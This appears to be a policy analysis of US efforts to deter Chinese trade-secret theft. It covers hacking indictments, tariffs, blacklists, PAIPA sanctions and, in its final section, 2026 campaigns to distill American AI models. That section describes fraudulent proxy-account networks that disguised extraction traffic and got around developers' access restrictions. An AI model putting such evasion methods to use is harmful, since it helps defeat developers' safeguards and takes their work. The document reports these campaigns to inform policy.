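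In November 2015 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and India, adopted almost the same rule at their summit in Antalya, Turkey. They affirmed that no country should "conduct or support" theft of intellectual property by computer to give companies an advantage. They dropped the word "knowingly", making the rule slightly stricter. The Washington Examiner's *G20 leaders get tough on cyber espionage* reported Obama's statement that the United States had drafted the G20's norms on cyberspace. The G20 set up no monitoring or penalties either, but its statement gave other governments an agreed text to which they could later hold China.

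### What FireEye counted

The best public data on what happened next come from FireEye's 2016 study. FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It used records from Mandiant's investigations of break-ins, a service that monitors customers' networks, and its own automatic detection products. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as cases where hackers got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were in 25 other countries.

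The number of compromises active each month fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before Obama and Xi reached their understanding. The number dropped further just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this drop to avoid bad publicity. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

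FireEye could count only the intrusions that it or its customers noticed. Investigators often discover a break-in months or years after it starts, so the count published in June 2016 probably understated intrusions in the most recent months. Late discovery is a less convincing explanation for the fall in 2014, because victims had two more years to find those intrusions. The monthly figures also appear to count an intrusion once for every month it lasted. If so, they would fall when companies removed hackers sooner, even if the hackers tried just as often.

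The figures don't measure how much was stolen. A break-in at a minor supplier counts the same as one that yields a company's most valuable designs. This matters a great deal for AI developers, because a state that gave up a hundred small intrusions but kept the one that reached the model weights would appear in the figures to have stopped almost entirely.

FireEye also did not separate the spying that China had promised to stop from other spying. Laura Galante, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it was difficult to know whether intruders worked for a state and whether their motives were economic (Fortune's *Data Sheet*, 2016). In one case, hackers gathered files on navigation software at an American technology company between August 2015 and March 2016. Such software could help a manufacturer or a missile programme, and FireEye could not tell which purpose the theft served without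 knowing where the files went.

Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. In several cases FireEye saw them collect passwords or set up hidden access but did not see them remove any data. Galante said her colleagues were no longer seeing data theft on the earlier scale. A drop of more than 90 per cent is too large for gaps in the data alone to explain. Chinese groups were therefore probably carrying out fewer of the easily detected intrusions that had been common in 2013, but it is much less certain that they were stealing fewer valuable secrets.

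### Why the intrusions fell

The timing supports the indictment of the five officers as a cause, because the fall began within weeks of it. James Lewis, an American specialist on cyber policy, said in November 2015 that the indictments had had "an amazing effect in China". The officers lost little beyond the chance to travel. But the indictment showed that American investigators could identify members of a secret military unit by name and photograph, and Chinese leaders may have taken the charges as a warning of tougher measures.

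The fall in hacking began before Obama signed his sanctions order in April 2015, so fear of sanctions cannot explain how it started. That fear better explains China's promise and the dip before Xi's visit. China had denied for years that it did any such hacking, and it changed its public position within weeks of reports that sanctions were coming.

Xi also had his own reasons to restrain the hackers. In January 2013 he announced a campaign against corrupt officials, which grew to cover soldiers and civil servants who used state resources for private ends. A military hacker who stole designs for a company in return for money was an obvious target. In February 2014 Xi took personal charge of a new body for internet security. The timing of these steps fits the fall in hacking as well as the timing of the indictment does. His main military reorganisation fits less well, because the new force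 that combined the army's cyber units was not created until 31 December 2015.

If Xi's reforms caused the fall in commercial hacking, it might have happened without American pressure. But the two explanations could be connected, because an American indictment showing that officers worked for a steel company would have been useful to Xi if he wanted to know which units he didn't control.

Some hackers may have become harder to detect. In *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, Goldsmith and Williams (2018) think the two most likely reasons for the apparent slowdown are better concealment and Xi's crackdown on freelance hacking. FireEye's evidence for concealment was mixed. One group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them in late 2014, but another used the same tools and servers against chemical companies from mid-2014 until June 2016. FireEye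 saw no coordinated change in methods, though its data would not have included the groups that hid best.

Later researchers thought that commercial hacking had moved from the PLA to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. This would fit a fall in hacking followed by a revival with fewer intrusions, carried out by a more careful organisation.

Data on victims outside the United States could help separate these explanations. Only Washington had threatened sanctions, so if fear of American penalties were the main cause, intrusions should have fallen mainly in the United States. FireEye reported an overall decline across the United States and the 25 other countries, but its monthly graph does not show the United States separately. It described one group that apparently stopped attacking American organisations after 2014 and then broke into organisations in Taiwan,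 India and Japan. That looks like a response to American pressure, but it also looks as if the theft shifted to countries that had made no threats.

FireEye attributed the decline to a combination of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and described the agreement as "one point amongst dramatic changes". The public evidence does not show how much each contributed, but it does show that the agreement came too late to have started the decline.

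### How the understanding came apart

In November 2017 American prosecutors unsealed charges accusing three employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security company, of stealing secrets from Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Goldsmith and Williams report that the United States had asked China for help before making the case public and received "no meaningful response". Answering such requests was the easiest part of the 2015 understanding to check.

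The alleged hacking by Boyusec's employees continued until May 2017, well after the 2015 promise. Private researchers had linked the company to the Ministry of State Security, but prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese state of sponsoring the hacking, so the case did not establish that the government had broken its promise. Boyusec closed down within about a month.

By early 2018 American researchers were reporting that Chinese theft of trade secrets had increased again. In March the US Trade Representative found that intrusions "in line with Chinese industrial policy goals" were continuing, and the Trump administration used this finding to justify its first tariffs on China. In October prosecutors charged two officers of the ministry's Jiangsu branch, and hackers they had recruited, with stealing designs for a jet engine. Those intrusions had ended in May 2015, so they did not breach the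 promise either.

The United States made its formal accusation on 20 December 2018, when prosecutors announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom the South China Morning Post identified as alleged members of the group APT10. According to the indictment, they had acted "in association with" the Ministry of State Security in a campaign that lasted twelve years. Part of the campaign targeted managed service providers, which run computer systems for other businesses. A hacker who gets into one provider can use its access to enter many of its clients' networks.

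The campaign had therefore continued through 2015 and 2016, when FireEye's figures were at their lowest. The campaign also shows why counting intrusions can mislead, because one break-in at a provider may expose more secrets than dozens of separate attacks on its clients.

On the day the indictment was announced, the US secretaries of state and homeland security said that China had violated the 2015 understanding. Twelve allies, including Britain, Japan and Germany, issued statements condemning China's conduct. Hinck and Maurer think the indictment made these statements possible by giving governments concrete evidence to cite. The G20 norm also helped, because it let countries outside the bilateral agreement complain that China had broken a promise to them.

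The United States still did not impose the penalty it had threatened in 2015. The administration considered sanctions on Chinese organisations involved in the APT10 campaign, but Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked them for fear of upsetting trade talks with Beijing, according to a *Washington Post* report that Goldsmith and Williams cite. By then Washington had used its cyber sanctions against Iranians, North Koreans and Russians, but never against China for commercial theft. Chinese officials had more than three years to learn that carrying out the threat would impose large costs on American companies, and that Washington was reluctant to accept those costs.

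### The argument over indictments

Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department official, and Williams, a China specialist at Yale, called the indictment strategy "a magnificent failure". They argued that a travel ban on a few officers could not outweigh commercial gains worth billions of dollars. They also thought that publicity without punishment was itself harmful, because it showed the world that the government had done almost nothing about thefts from American companies, which might encourage other thieves. They admitted that they could not tell whether secret American operations were achieving more.

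Defenders of the strategy reply that charges should not be judged by deterrence alone. John Carlin, who oversaw the early cases at the Justice Department, described them as part of a package that also included sanctions and diplomacy. *What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) lists other benefits. Charges make evidence public in a form that prosecutors must be ready to prove. They expose hackers' methods, which helps companies defend themselves, and give other agencies a basis for sanctions or export controls. They may also make private hackers less willing to work for a foreign state, because anyone charged risks arrest in countries that have an extradition treaty with the United States.

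Hinck and Maurer concede that there is little evidence on that last point, because nobody has tracked what happened to most of the people charged. They counted 24 cases against 93 foreign nationals linked to several states, and the authorities had arrested only 6 per cent of those people. They also accept that charges have not harmed governments enough to make them stop, and that each new case puts less diplomatic pressure on the accused state than the one before.

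The two sides mostly agree that charges alone are too weak to deter theft. Goldsmith and Williams overreach when they treat continuing theft as proof that the indictments failed. The indictments may have prevented some thefts, just as police can reduce burglary without ending it. But defenders of the indictments cannot show how many, and their best candidate for a success, the fall in hacking that began in 2014, has several other possible causes.

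### China's account

China denies that it engaged in commercial hacking. At the news conference in 2015, Xi said his country "strongly opposes and combats the theft of commercial secrets". He invited the United States to raise its concerns through existing channels and asked it not to politicise the issue. After the charges of December 2018, China's foreign ministry said the government had never taken part in stealing commercial secrets or supported anyone who did. It accused the United States of inventing the facts and told it to withdraw the case.

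On this account, China kept its promise throughout, and the fall in intrusions is not evidence about its policy. That is hard to believe given the detail in the American charges and the number of governments that accepted them. But China denied the breach without claiming that states may hack for commercial gain, so it left the rule in place. The understanding included no way to settle the disagreement. A trial would at least have tested the American evidence, but WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?* points out that most of the Chinese hackers charged by the United States remain in China and are unlikely ever to appear in an American court.

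## Have tariffs, sanctions and blacklists reduced trade-secret theft since 2018?

After the 2015 understanding broke down, the United States began to impose penalties that it had mostly just threatened before. It put tariffs on most Chinese goods, blocked American suppliers from selling to a chipmaker accused of theft, and in 2026 used a sanctions law written for trade-secret theft for the first time. China rewrote several laws under this pressure, and the chipmaker missed its chance to become a large producer. But no public evidence shows that theft fell, and US trade officials concluded in 2024 that Chinese hacking for technology had become more aggressive.

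### Tariffs on most Chinese goods

Section 301 is the US trade law that lets the government investigate foreign trade practices and impose tariffs in response. The US Trade Representative (USTR) runs the investigations and does not need a court's approval to act. In March 2018, USTR found that China pressed foreign companies to hand over technology in return for permission to operate there, and that its licensing rules favoured Chinese buyers of foreign technology. It also found that China directed Chinese companies to buy American ones for their know-how, and that it carried out and supported intrusions into American companies' networks to take trade secrets and other confidential information. USTR's *Four-Year Review of Actions Taken in the Section 301 Investigation* (2024) restates these four findings.

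The tariffs were a response to all four practices, though only the last is theft in the ordinary sense. The first tariffs, in July 2018, put a 25 per cent duty on Chinese goods worth $34 billion a year. By September 2019 the tariffs covered about $370 billion of goods, roughly two-thirds of US imports from China. China answered each round with duties that reached more than $100 billion of American goods and hit soybean farmers especially hard. The US government promised farmers up to $28 billion in aid over two years, so American taxpayers bore part of the tariffs' cost.

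China also complained to the WTO, and in September 2020 a panel ruled that the tariffs were unlawful because they applied to China alone and exceeded the ceilings the United States had accepted. The United States had argued that it was protecting public morals, which WTO rules allow, because Americans regard theft and unfair competition as wrong. The panel accepted that such standards could count as public morals, but rejected the defence because the United States had not shown how taxing the products it chose would protect them. A tariff limited to goods made with stolen secrets might have been easier to defend.

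The ruling had no practical effect. The United States blocked it in October 2020 by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had too few judges to hear the case, and China had already been retaliating without permission since 2018.

### What China promised in Phase One

In January 2020 the United States and China signed the Phase One agreement. The United States halved its most recent tariff, on about $120 billion of Chinese goods, from 15 to 7.5 per cent and kept its other tariffs. China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American exports over two years and to strengthen its intellectual property law.

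China agreed that its trade-secret law would treat electronic intrusion as a form of theft and cover anyone who stole secrets, not just competing businesses. Once an owner had shown a reasonable indication of theft, the accused would have to show that no theft had occurred. Police would be able to open a criminal case before the owner had proved a financial loss, and officials would have to protect secrets that companies gave to regulators.

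These promises concern the law that China applies to people and companies. The agreement did not repeat the Chinese government's 2015 promise not to hack companies for commercial gain, although state hacking was one of the four reasons for the tariffs. If a Chinese intelligence service stole an American company's secrets, the company would have to rely on Chinese police and courts to act against that service.

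The Phase One agreement had unusually strict enforcement terms. If talks between officials failed to settle a complaint, the complaining government could impose a proportionate penalty without going to a panel. The other government could not retaliate if it accepted that the complainant had acted in good faith, and its remedy if it thought otherwise was to leave the agreement. This process avoids the delays of the WTO, but it lets the complainant decide whether its own complaint is valid.

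China bought none of the extra $200 billion, according to the economist Chad Bown. Washington did not penalize China under the agreement. In October 2025 USTR opened a new Section 301 investigation into whether China had kept its commitments. ITIF's *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), a submission from an American technology think tank, argued that China had failed in every area, including intellectual property and technology transfer.

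Mark Cohen, a former US patent official who specialises in Chinese law, had a more mixed view of the legal reforms. *Comparing IP Commitments and Implementation*, a chart on his blog China IPR, lists China's Phase One promises alongside those it made in 2016 at the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, a regular US–China negotiation, and compares both with what China did. Cohen uses "regifting" for reforms already under way that China presented again as concessions.

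| Subject of the promise | What China did | Cohen's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Civil lawsuits over trade secrets | Amended its unfair-competition law in 2019 and issued court guidance in 2020 | Regifting, with partial reform of the rules on evidence |
| Secrets submitted to regulators | Wrote protection into several laws and regulations | Implemented |
| Criminal enforcement | Amended the criminal law and revised the standards for prosecution | Implemented, building on the 2016 promise |
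| Enforcement by the market regulator | Issued rules in 2026 | "Wait-it-out", with rules of limited authority |

Chinese courts granted preliminary injunctions in trade-secret cases well before 2020, including one to the American drug company Eli Lilly against a former employee. Phase One made the practice more formal. Cohen also says foreign companies have made limited use of the civil remedies, so even an improvement in the law may have changed little for them.

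The tariffs may have pushed China to change its trade-secret law before it signed the Phase One deal. China amended its unfair-competition law in April 2019, nine months after the first tariffs and nine months before the signing. The amendment added electronic intrusion as a form of trade-secret theft and changed the burden of proof, as American negotiators wanted. Phase One repeated these changes, but that does not prove the tariffs achieved nothing. The criminal reforms are the most likely to be new, though one of them created an offence of passing Chinese trade secrets to foreigners, which protects China's companies more than America's.

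### What the 2024 review found

In May 2024, USTR published its legally required four-year review of the tariffs, which the Biden administration had kept. It found that the tariffs had encouraged China to drop joint-venture requirements in some industries and to prohibit officials from forcing companies to transfer technology. On theft, however, it found that China had "persisted and even become more aggressive", particularly through hacking.

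The tariffs hurt China. Its share of American imports fell from 21.6 per cent in 2017 to 13.7 per cent in 2023. USTR quotes a former Chinese official's estimate that the damage could reach 0.5 per cent of China's GDP, or $308 billion over five years. Some of the trade probably moved through other countries, so the fall in import share exaggerates the loss. Even so, the penalty was much larger than any that a WTO arbitrator has authorised.

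USTR's evidence that theft had worsened is weaker. It counted at least 31 people and companies that the Justice Department had charged since January 2018 with stealing on behalf of the Chinese government or with its support. But charges often come years after the theft, and a rise in charges may mean prosecutors were working harder. USTR also cited the security company CrowdStrike, which attributed 67 per cent of state-sponsored intrusions between mid-2020 and mid-2021 to China. That figure compares China with other countries in a single year and doesn't show whether China was hacking more than in 2017.

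The agency was also defending its own policy. It argued for keeping the tariffs because they had partly worked, and for raising some of them because China had not stopped, so almost any mixture of results would have supported the same recommendation. It chose goods for higher tariffs, including electric cars, semiconductors, syringes and face masks, mostly because the US government wanted to make more of them at home or depend less on China. A tariff on syringes seems unlikely to affect whether China orders hackers to steal trade secrets.

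There is a simpler reason why such a large penalty might have deterred so little. A tariff that is already in force costs China the same whether or not its agencies carry out another theft. If *q*₁ is the chance of suffering a penalty of size *P* after stealing, and *q*₀ is the chance of suffering it without stealing, then theft adds only

(*q*₁ − *q*₀) × *P*

to the expected cost. For a standing tariff both chances are close to one, and the difference is close to zero however large *P* becomes. The threat of a further increase could restore the difference, and so could a promise to remove the tariff if theft stopped. Washington never said clearly how much relief China would get for ending theft alone. Besides, it could not have observed whether China had done so.

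In April 2026 USTR kept China on its priority watch list for intellectual property, with trade secrets still among its concerns, according to National Law Review's *China Retains Priority Watch List Status in USTR's 2026 Special 301 Report* (2026).

### Fujian Jinhua and the Entity List

A tariff falls on all of a country's exporters, nearly all of whom have stolen nothing. The Commerce Department can instead target individual foreign parties by adding them to its Entity List, which means they need a licence to receive US-controlled goods and technology. Listing works best against a company that cannot operate without American equipment, as was the case with Fujian Jinhua.

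Jinhua, a state-owned company, was building a $6 billion memory-chip plant in south-eastern China. It had little experience with this kind of chip, so it paid United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop the technology. UMC hired engineers from the Taiwanese branch of Micron, the American memory-chip company. American prosecutors alleged that some of these engineers brought Micron's designs and manufacturing methods to UMC, and that Jinhua was part of the plan.

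The Commerce Department listed Jinhua in late October 2018, days before the Justice Department announced criminal charges. Commerce said it acted because Jinhua's new production, probably based on American technology, threatened the survival of American companies that supplied memory chips for military systems, not because of theft itself. To list a company, officials need reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy, but they do not need to convince a judge that it has committed a crime.

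The effect was quick. American equipment makers withdrew their engineers from the plant, UMC suspended the joint project, and Jinhua missed its planned start of mass production. Jinhua survived, but it did not become the large competitor Micron had feared. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to a trade-secret offence and paid a $60 million fine.

In February 2024, Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted Jinhua after a non-jury trial, more than five years after Commerce had blacklisted it. She concluded that prosecutors had failed to prove that the company misappropriated Micron's data, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker cleared spying charges US criminal trade secrets case*. Micron said in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker defeats US DOJ espionage charges* that the two companies had already settled and dropped all litigation between them. Jinhua remained on the Entity List after the acquittal.

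The acquittal means that prosecutors did not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Jinhua, the state-owned company that stood to gain, was criminally responsible. UMC's guilty plea is still strong evidence that somebody took Micron's secrets. If the US government had waited for the verdict before acting, Jinhua would have had five years to build its business on the disputed technology.

The first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company ended without a conviction of the company. American prosecutors charged Pangang Group in 2012 with buying secrets stolen from the chemical company DuPont. They alleged that a California engineer, Walter Liew, had signed contracts worth about $28 million to supply DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Liew received a 15-year sentence in 2014. Pangang disputed for years whether prosecutors had properly served it with a summons, then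 claimed immunity as an arm of the Chinese state. It lost those arguments, and its trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later the Justice Department dropped the case permanently without explaining why, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* recounts.

But acting quickly on a low standard of proof makes it more likely that honest companies will suffer too. Suppose a listing would cost a company $5 billion. If officials list 60 per cent of thieves and 20 per cent of honest competitors in the same industry, stealing raises a company's risk of being listed by only 40 percentage points. The expected penalty for stealing is therefore $2 billion, rather than the $3 billion it would be if no honest companies were listed. A Chinese company that expects the United States to blacklist it for succeeding in a strategic industry has little reason to stay honest.

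The government could reduce this problem by publishing more of its evidence, and by removing from the list any company that is acquitted or shows it developed its technology independently. It did neither for Jinhua, perhaps because it had formally listed the company for the threat it posed to American suppliers, which an acquittal did not remove.

The Commerce Department's listing of Jinhua also did not stop other Chinese companies from advancing. ChangXin Memory Technologies has since become China's largest maker of the same kind of chip, and South Korean prosecutors have accused former Samsung employees of leaking memory-chip technology to it. The alleged leaks suggest that disabling one company left Chinese demand for such secrets intact. They do not show that the listing failed to deter anyone, because some of them began around 2016, before Jinhua was listed.

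### Who can be sanctioned under PAIPA

The Entity List restricts what a company can buy, while blocking sanctions freeze its assets and bar dealings with it, which can also cut it off from banks and customers. A 2014 law lets the president impose blocking sanctions on foreigners responsible for economic espionage by computer, and President Obama's order of April 2015 authorized similar sanctions. Neither was used to sanction China for commercial theft in the years when officials complained about it most.

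Congress passed the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (PAIPA; U.S. Congress, 2023) to make penalties harder to avoid. The act requires the president to report to Congress at least once a year, naming any foreign person who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must have happened on or after 5 January 2023, and it must have contributed materially to, or be reasonably likely to lead to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability.

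The law also applies to those who significantly supported a theft, companies that the thieves own or control, and the chief executives and directors of companies that the report names. It treats people as acting knowingly if they should have known, so a company that received a remarkably capable stolen AI model from an unexplained source could not escape the law by failing to ask where it came from.

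For each foreign company it names, the president must choose at least five penalties from a menu of twelve:

- blocking its property, or adding it to the Entity List;
- denying it American export credit, large loans from American banks, or US support for loans from international institutions;
- restricting its role in US government finance, if it is a bank, or its sales to the US government;
- barring its foreign-exchange dealings, its bank transfers, or American investment in it;
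- excluding its officers from the country, or imposing penalties on its top executives personally.

Individuals named under PAIPA automatically face blocked property and a visa ban, but the president decides whom to name and can waive the sanctions in the national interest. The law gives no power to restrict imports of goods, so a sanctioned manufacturer could in principle keep shipping products to American customers if those customers could find a lawful way to pay. This exception does not mention services, and an AI model offered over the internet would probably count as a service. The law expires in January 2030.

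### Stolen hacking tools and a Russian broker

The first PAIPA sanctions came on 24 February 2026, more than three years after the law took effect. They targeted the Russian broker Matrix (which trades as Operation Zero), its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates. Peter Williams, an Australian manager at an American defence contractor, had sold the broker eight stolen "zero-day" exploits for $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, according to the U.S. State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft* (2026). Such exploits are techniques for breaking into software through flaws its makers have not yet fixed. Williams's employer had made these ones for the US government and selected allies.

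The State Department imposed five penalties on the two companies, the minimum. It blocked their property and restricted large loans, foreign exchange, bank transfers and investment. The last four add little, since blocking already prohibits almost every transaction they cover. The Treasury separately blocked Zelenyuk, his two companies and four associates under the amended 2015 order. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* explains that any company in which blocked persons together own at least half is also blocked. On the same day, a judge in Washington sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison.

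This case resembles the theft of model weights in some ways. An insider copied digital files, a foreign broker paid for them, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. But software companies can make a stolen exploit useless by fixing the flaws it depends on, whereas an AI developer has no equivalent remedy for a stolen model.

The case was an easy test of deterrence for Washington because the broker openly advertised to the Russian government, the United States had already cut most large Russian banks out of its financial system, and few American companies stood to lose business. The State Department said that Zelenyuk had probably set up his Emirati company partly to get around existing sanctions on Russian bank accounts. A broker who had already planned for sanctions would not lose much from new ones. The Emirati company was probably the more useful target, because a business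 that hopes to sell across Asia and the Middle East needs banks that deal in dollars.

Steptoe, an American law firm, thinks the sanctions may mark a broader approach to trade-secret theft, and points out that PAIPA covers theft by any method, not just hacking. Washington used the law again in October 2026, against Linwei Ding's company and its investors. Both cases involved small organisations, so a large Chinese technology company can't infer from them how it would be treated.

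### The European version

The EU created its own cyber sanctions in May 2019. They allow it to freeze the assets of people and organisations behind serious cyberattacks from outside the EU, forbid Europeans to give them money, and ban individuals from travelling to the EU. Commercial espionage can qualify because the EU can consider the data stolen and the economic benefit to the attacker when it decides whether an attack is serious enough. The sanctions don't cover theft by an employee who carries files out of a building.

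The EU first used these powers in July 2020, against six people and three organisations from Russia, China and North Korea. They included two Chinese men, Gao Qiang and Zhang Shilong, and a technology company in Tianjin. The EU accused these three of involvement in the campaign against managed service providers that the United States had blamed on the hacking group APT10. European governments thus imposed a penalty that the US government had held back.

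EU governments could agree to sanction Zhang partly because EU law distinguishes sanctions on individuals from a formal accusation that a foreign state is responsible, so they did not have to agree on whether to blame China. All the member states must approve each listing, and the people listed can challenge it in EU courts. The Council of the EU therefore needs evidence that it can show to judges, whereas American officials can rely more heavily on secret intelligence. By January 2025 the list contained only 17 people and four organisations, many of them connected with Russian military intelligence.

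An asset freeze has almost no effect on a Chinese hacker with no European bank account. Nobody has shown that the sanctions listings changed Chinese hacking, and their main value may be in showing that more than one government believed the evidence.

### Keeping products out of the American market

Companies can also seek a penalty themselves. Under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930, the US International Trade Commission (ITC), an independent federal agency, can ban imports made with stolen trade secrets. The ITC does not need jurisdiction over the foreign company because it acts against the goods. The company seeking the ban must show that it had a protectable secret, that somebody misappropriated it, and that the imports injure or threaten an American industry. Most cases take about 16 to 18 months, according to Foley & Lardner. The president then has 60 days to overturn a ban on policy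 grounds.

The United States can ban imports made with stolen secrets even if the theft took place abroad. In 2011 an American appeals court upheld a ban on Chinese railway wheels made with secrets taken from an American company's licensee in China. The territorial problem with WTO complaints therefore doesn't arise, at least under American law.

An import ban can be powerful against a company that needs American customers. In February 2021 the US International Trade Commission (ITC) barred imports of most of the South Korean company SK Innovation's electric-car batteries for ten years, in a case brought by its rival LG. Two months later SK agreed to pay LG about $1.8 billion. The ITC had ruled against SK partly because it destroyed evidence, an approach that makes it somewhat harder for thieves to escape penalties by hiding proof. But SK was a private company with large American investments,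 and LG accused it of hiring away employees, not of receiving files from an intelligence service.

U.S. Steel's case against Chinese steelmakers was much closer to state espionage. In April 2016 the company alleged that hackers had broken into a researcher's computer in January 2011 and stolen the methods for making advanced high-strength steel, which lets carmakers build lighter cars without losing strength. Steel Market Update (2016) reported that the Chinese companies had been trying to make this steel but, according to the complaint, could not yet do so commercially when the intrusion happened. U.S. Steel said that the state-owned company Baosteel then used the stolen methods. U.S. Steel had unusual support for its suspicions because American prosecutors had already charged Chinese military officers over a 2010 hack of the company.

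U.S. Steel withdrew the hacking claim in February 2017, before any ruling. In *United States Steel Corporation Announces Action On Section 337 Case* (2017), the company complained that the law was written decades earlier without cyber theft in mind and left companies with an "unbearable burden". *美國鋼鐵公司撤回對中國寶鋼公司之營業秘密控訴* (陳, 2017), an article in a Taiwanese university's trade-law newsletter, says the company had struggled to produce the necessary evidence within the time limits. Steel Market Update (2018) reported that U.S. Steel's other two claims, about price-fixing and false labels of origin, had failed by March 2018.

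U.S. Steel could not use the charges over the 2010 intrusion to prove who carried out the one in 2011, or how the files got from the hackers to a steelworks. A company has no intelligence service to find this out. The US government may know, but it would have to reveal how it knows to the ITC, whose cases involve lawyers for both sides. The ITC's speed helps most owners of stolen secrets, but it made proving the case harder for U.S. Steel.

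In 2015 the same appeals court also held that the ITC's powers cover material things, not data sent electronically. The ITC could therefore ban a robot or phone that contained a stolen model, but it could not block a chatbot that ran on servers in China. PAIPA has almost the opposite gap, since it can be used against the service but not the imported robot. To keep both out, a government would need to use the two laws together or pass a new one.

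### Why nobody can measure the effect on theft

A fair test of these penalties would compare theft with and without them, but no such comparison exists. The tariffs applied to all of China at once, while the United States was also expanding its investigations, screening investments more closely and restricting chip exports. Chinese agencies were changing too, as the work of hacking companies moved from the army to the civilian intelligence service. If theft had fallen sharply after 2018, it would have been difficult to say why. It apparently did not, but defenders of the tariffs can still argue that theft would have grown faster without them.

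Researchers might get closer to an answer by comparing victims in different countries. European and Japanese companies have many of the secrets that China wants, but their governments did not impose comparable tariffs. If Chinese hackers had shifted from American companies to European and Japanese ones after 2018, that would suggest that American penalties had some influence. But the comparison is unreliable because companies in the three places don't detect and report intrusions equally well.

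More penalties would not do much to reduce trade-secret theft, but better-aimed ones might. When the United States sanctions a company for a particular theft, investigators can see whether its banks, suppliers and customers leave, and whether similar companies become more careful about where their technology comes from. The October 2026 sanctions on Ding's investors could test this, because a start-up fund can ask founders about their files before investing. A tariff on furniture gave Ding no reason to hesitate. He began copying Google's files in 2022, four years into the tariffs. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that prosecutors said the files let him "skip huge parts of the design process".

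The damage to Jinhua is the clearest effect so far of any of these tools on a company accused of theft. It made the disputed technology harder to use. In the earlier comparison of gains and penalties, the listing reduced *B*, the value of a successful theft, and this effect did not depend on Chinese leaders fearing penalties. Jinhua was vulnerable because it still needed foreign machines and engineers to mass-produce chips. A company that receives stolen model weights needs computing power, but it may already own enough to start using the model the same day.

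## What has the United States done about the copying of its AI models, and has it worked?

Throughout 2026 the United States accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models and threatened to punish them. By early December it had apparently not penalised any AI developer for copying. Anonymous sources said some Chinese models were still delayed, partly because American developers had made their models harder to copy.

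The copying is done by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation yields less than stealing a model's weights, but it should be easier to deter. American developers can find suspicious accounts in their own records, and the suspects are companies that want foreign customers, investors and chips, which they could lose. These companies also have to keep copying, because each new American model has abilities the last one lacked, so a threat made after one campaign could still prevent the next.

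### What the companies disclosed in February

American developers had suspected for some time that Chinese rivals were copying their models. In 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people apparently linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that seemed to reason about as well as OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

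Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* recounts how three American developers described the practice in more detail in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect answers from OpenAI's models automatically and had found ways around the company's access restrictions. Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models. Anthropic gave the most precise figures, attributing 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude to the laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

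The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which a busy customer could easily reach. The three companies bought access from commercial proxy services, which run large networks of accounts and resell them. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated requests to disguise it. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it within hours.

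The companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax, which accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot also wanted to learn how Claude uses tools, and how it reasons through long tasks. DeepSeek used Claude partly to grade answers, and trained its own model on the grades.

These figures come from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. They are counts of questions and don't measure how much the Chinese models improved. The Just Security article, whose author works at the Law Reform Institute and favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can hardly measure the benefit of any one campaign.

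### From a memorandum to a sanctions threat

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy responded on 23 April with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In it the office's director, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a second article by the same author, lists what Kratsios promised in response. The government would share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, work with them on better defences, and "explore a range of measures" to hold the foreign actors accountable. Only the last promise concerns punishment, and it commits the government only to considering it.

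The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

In June the administration held off on adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. An interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration wanted to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026), *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. The panel may have approved DeepSeek's listing for reasons other than distillation. But Chinese companies could see that diplomatic concerns might delay a penalty even after officials had approved it.

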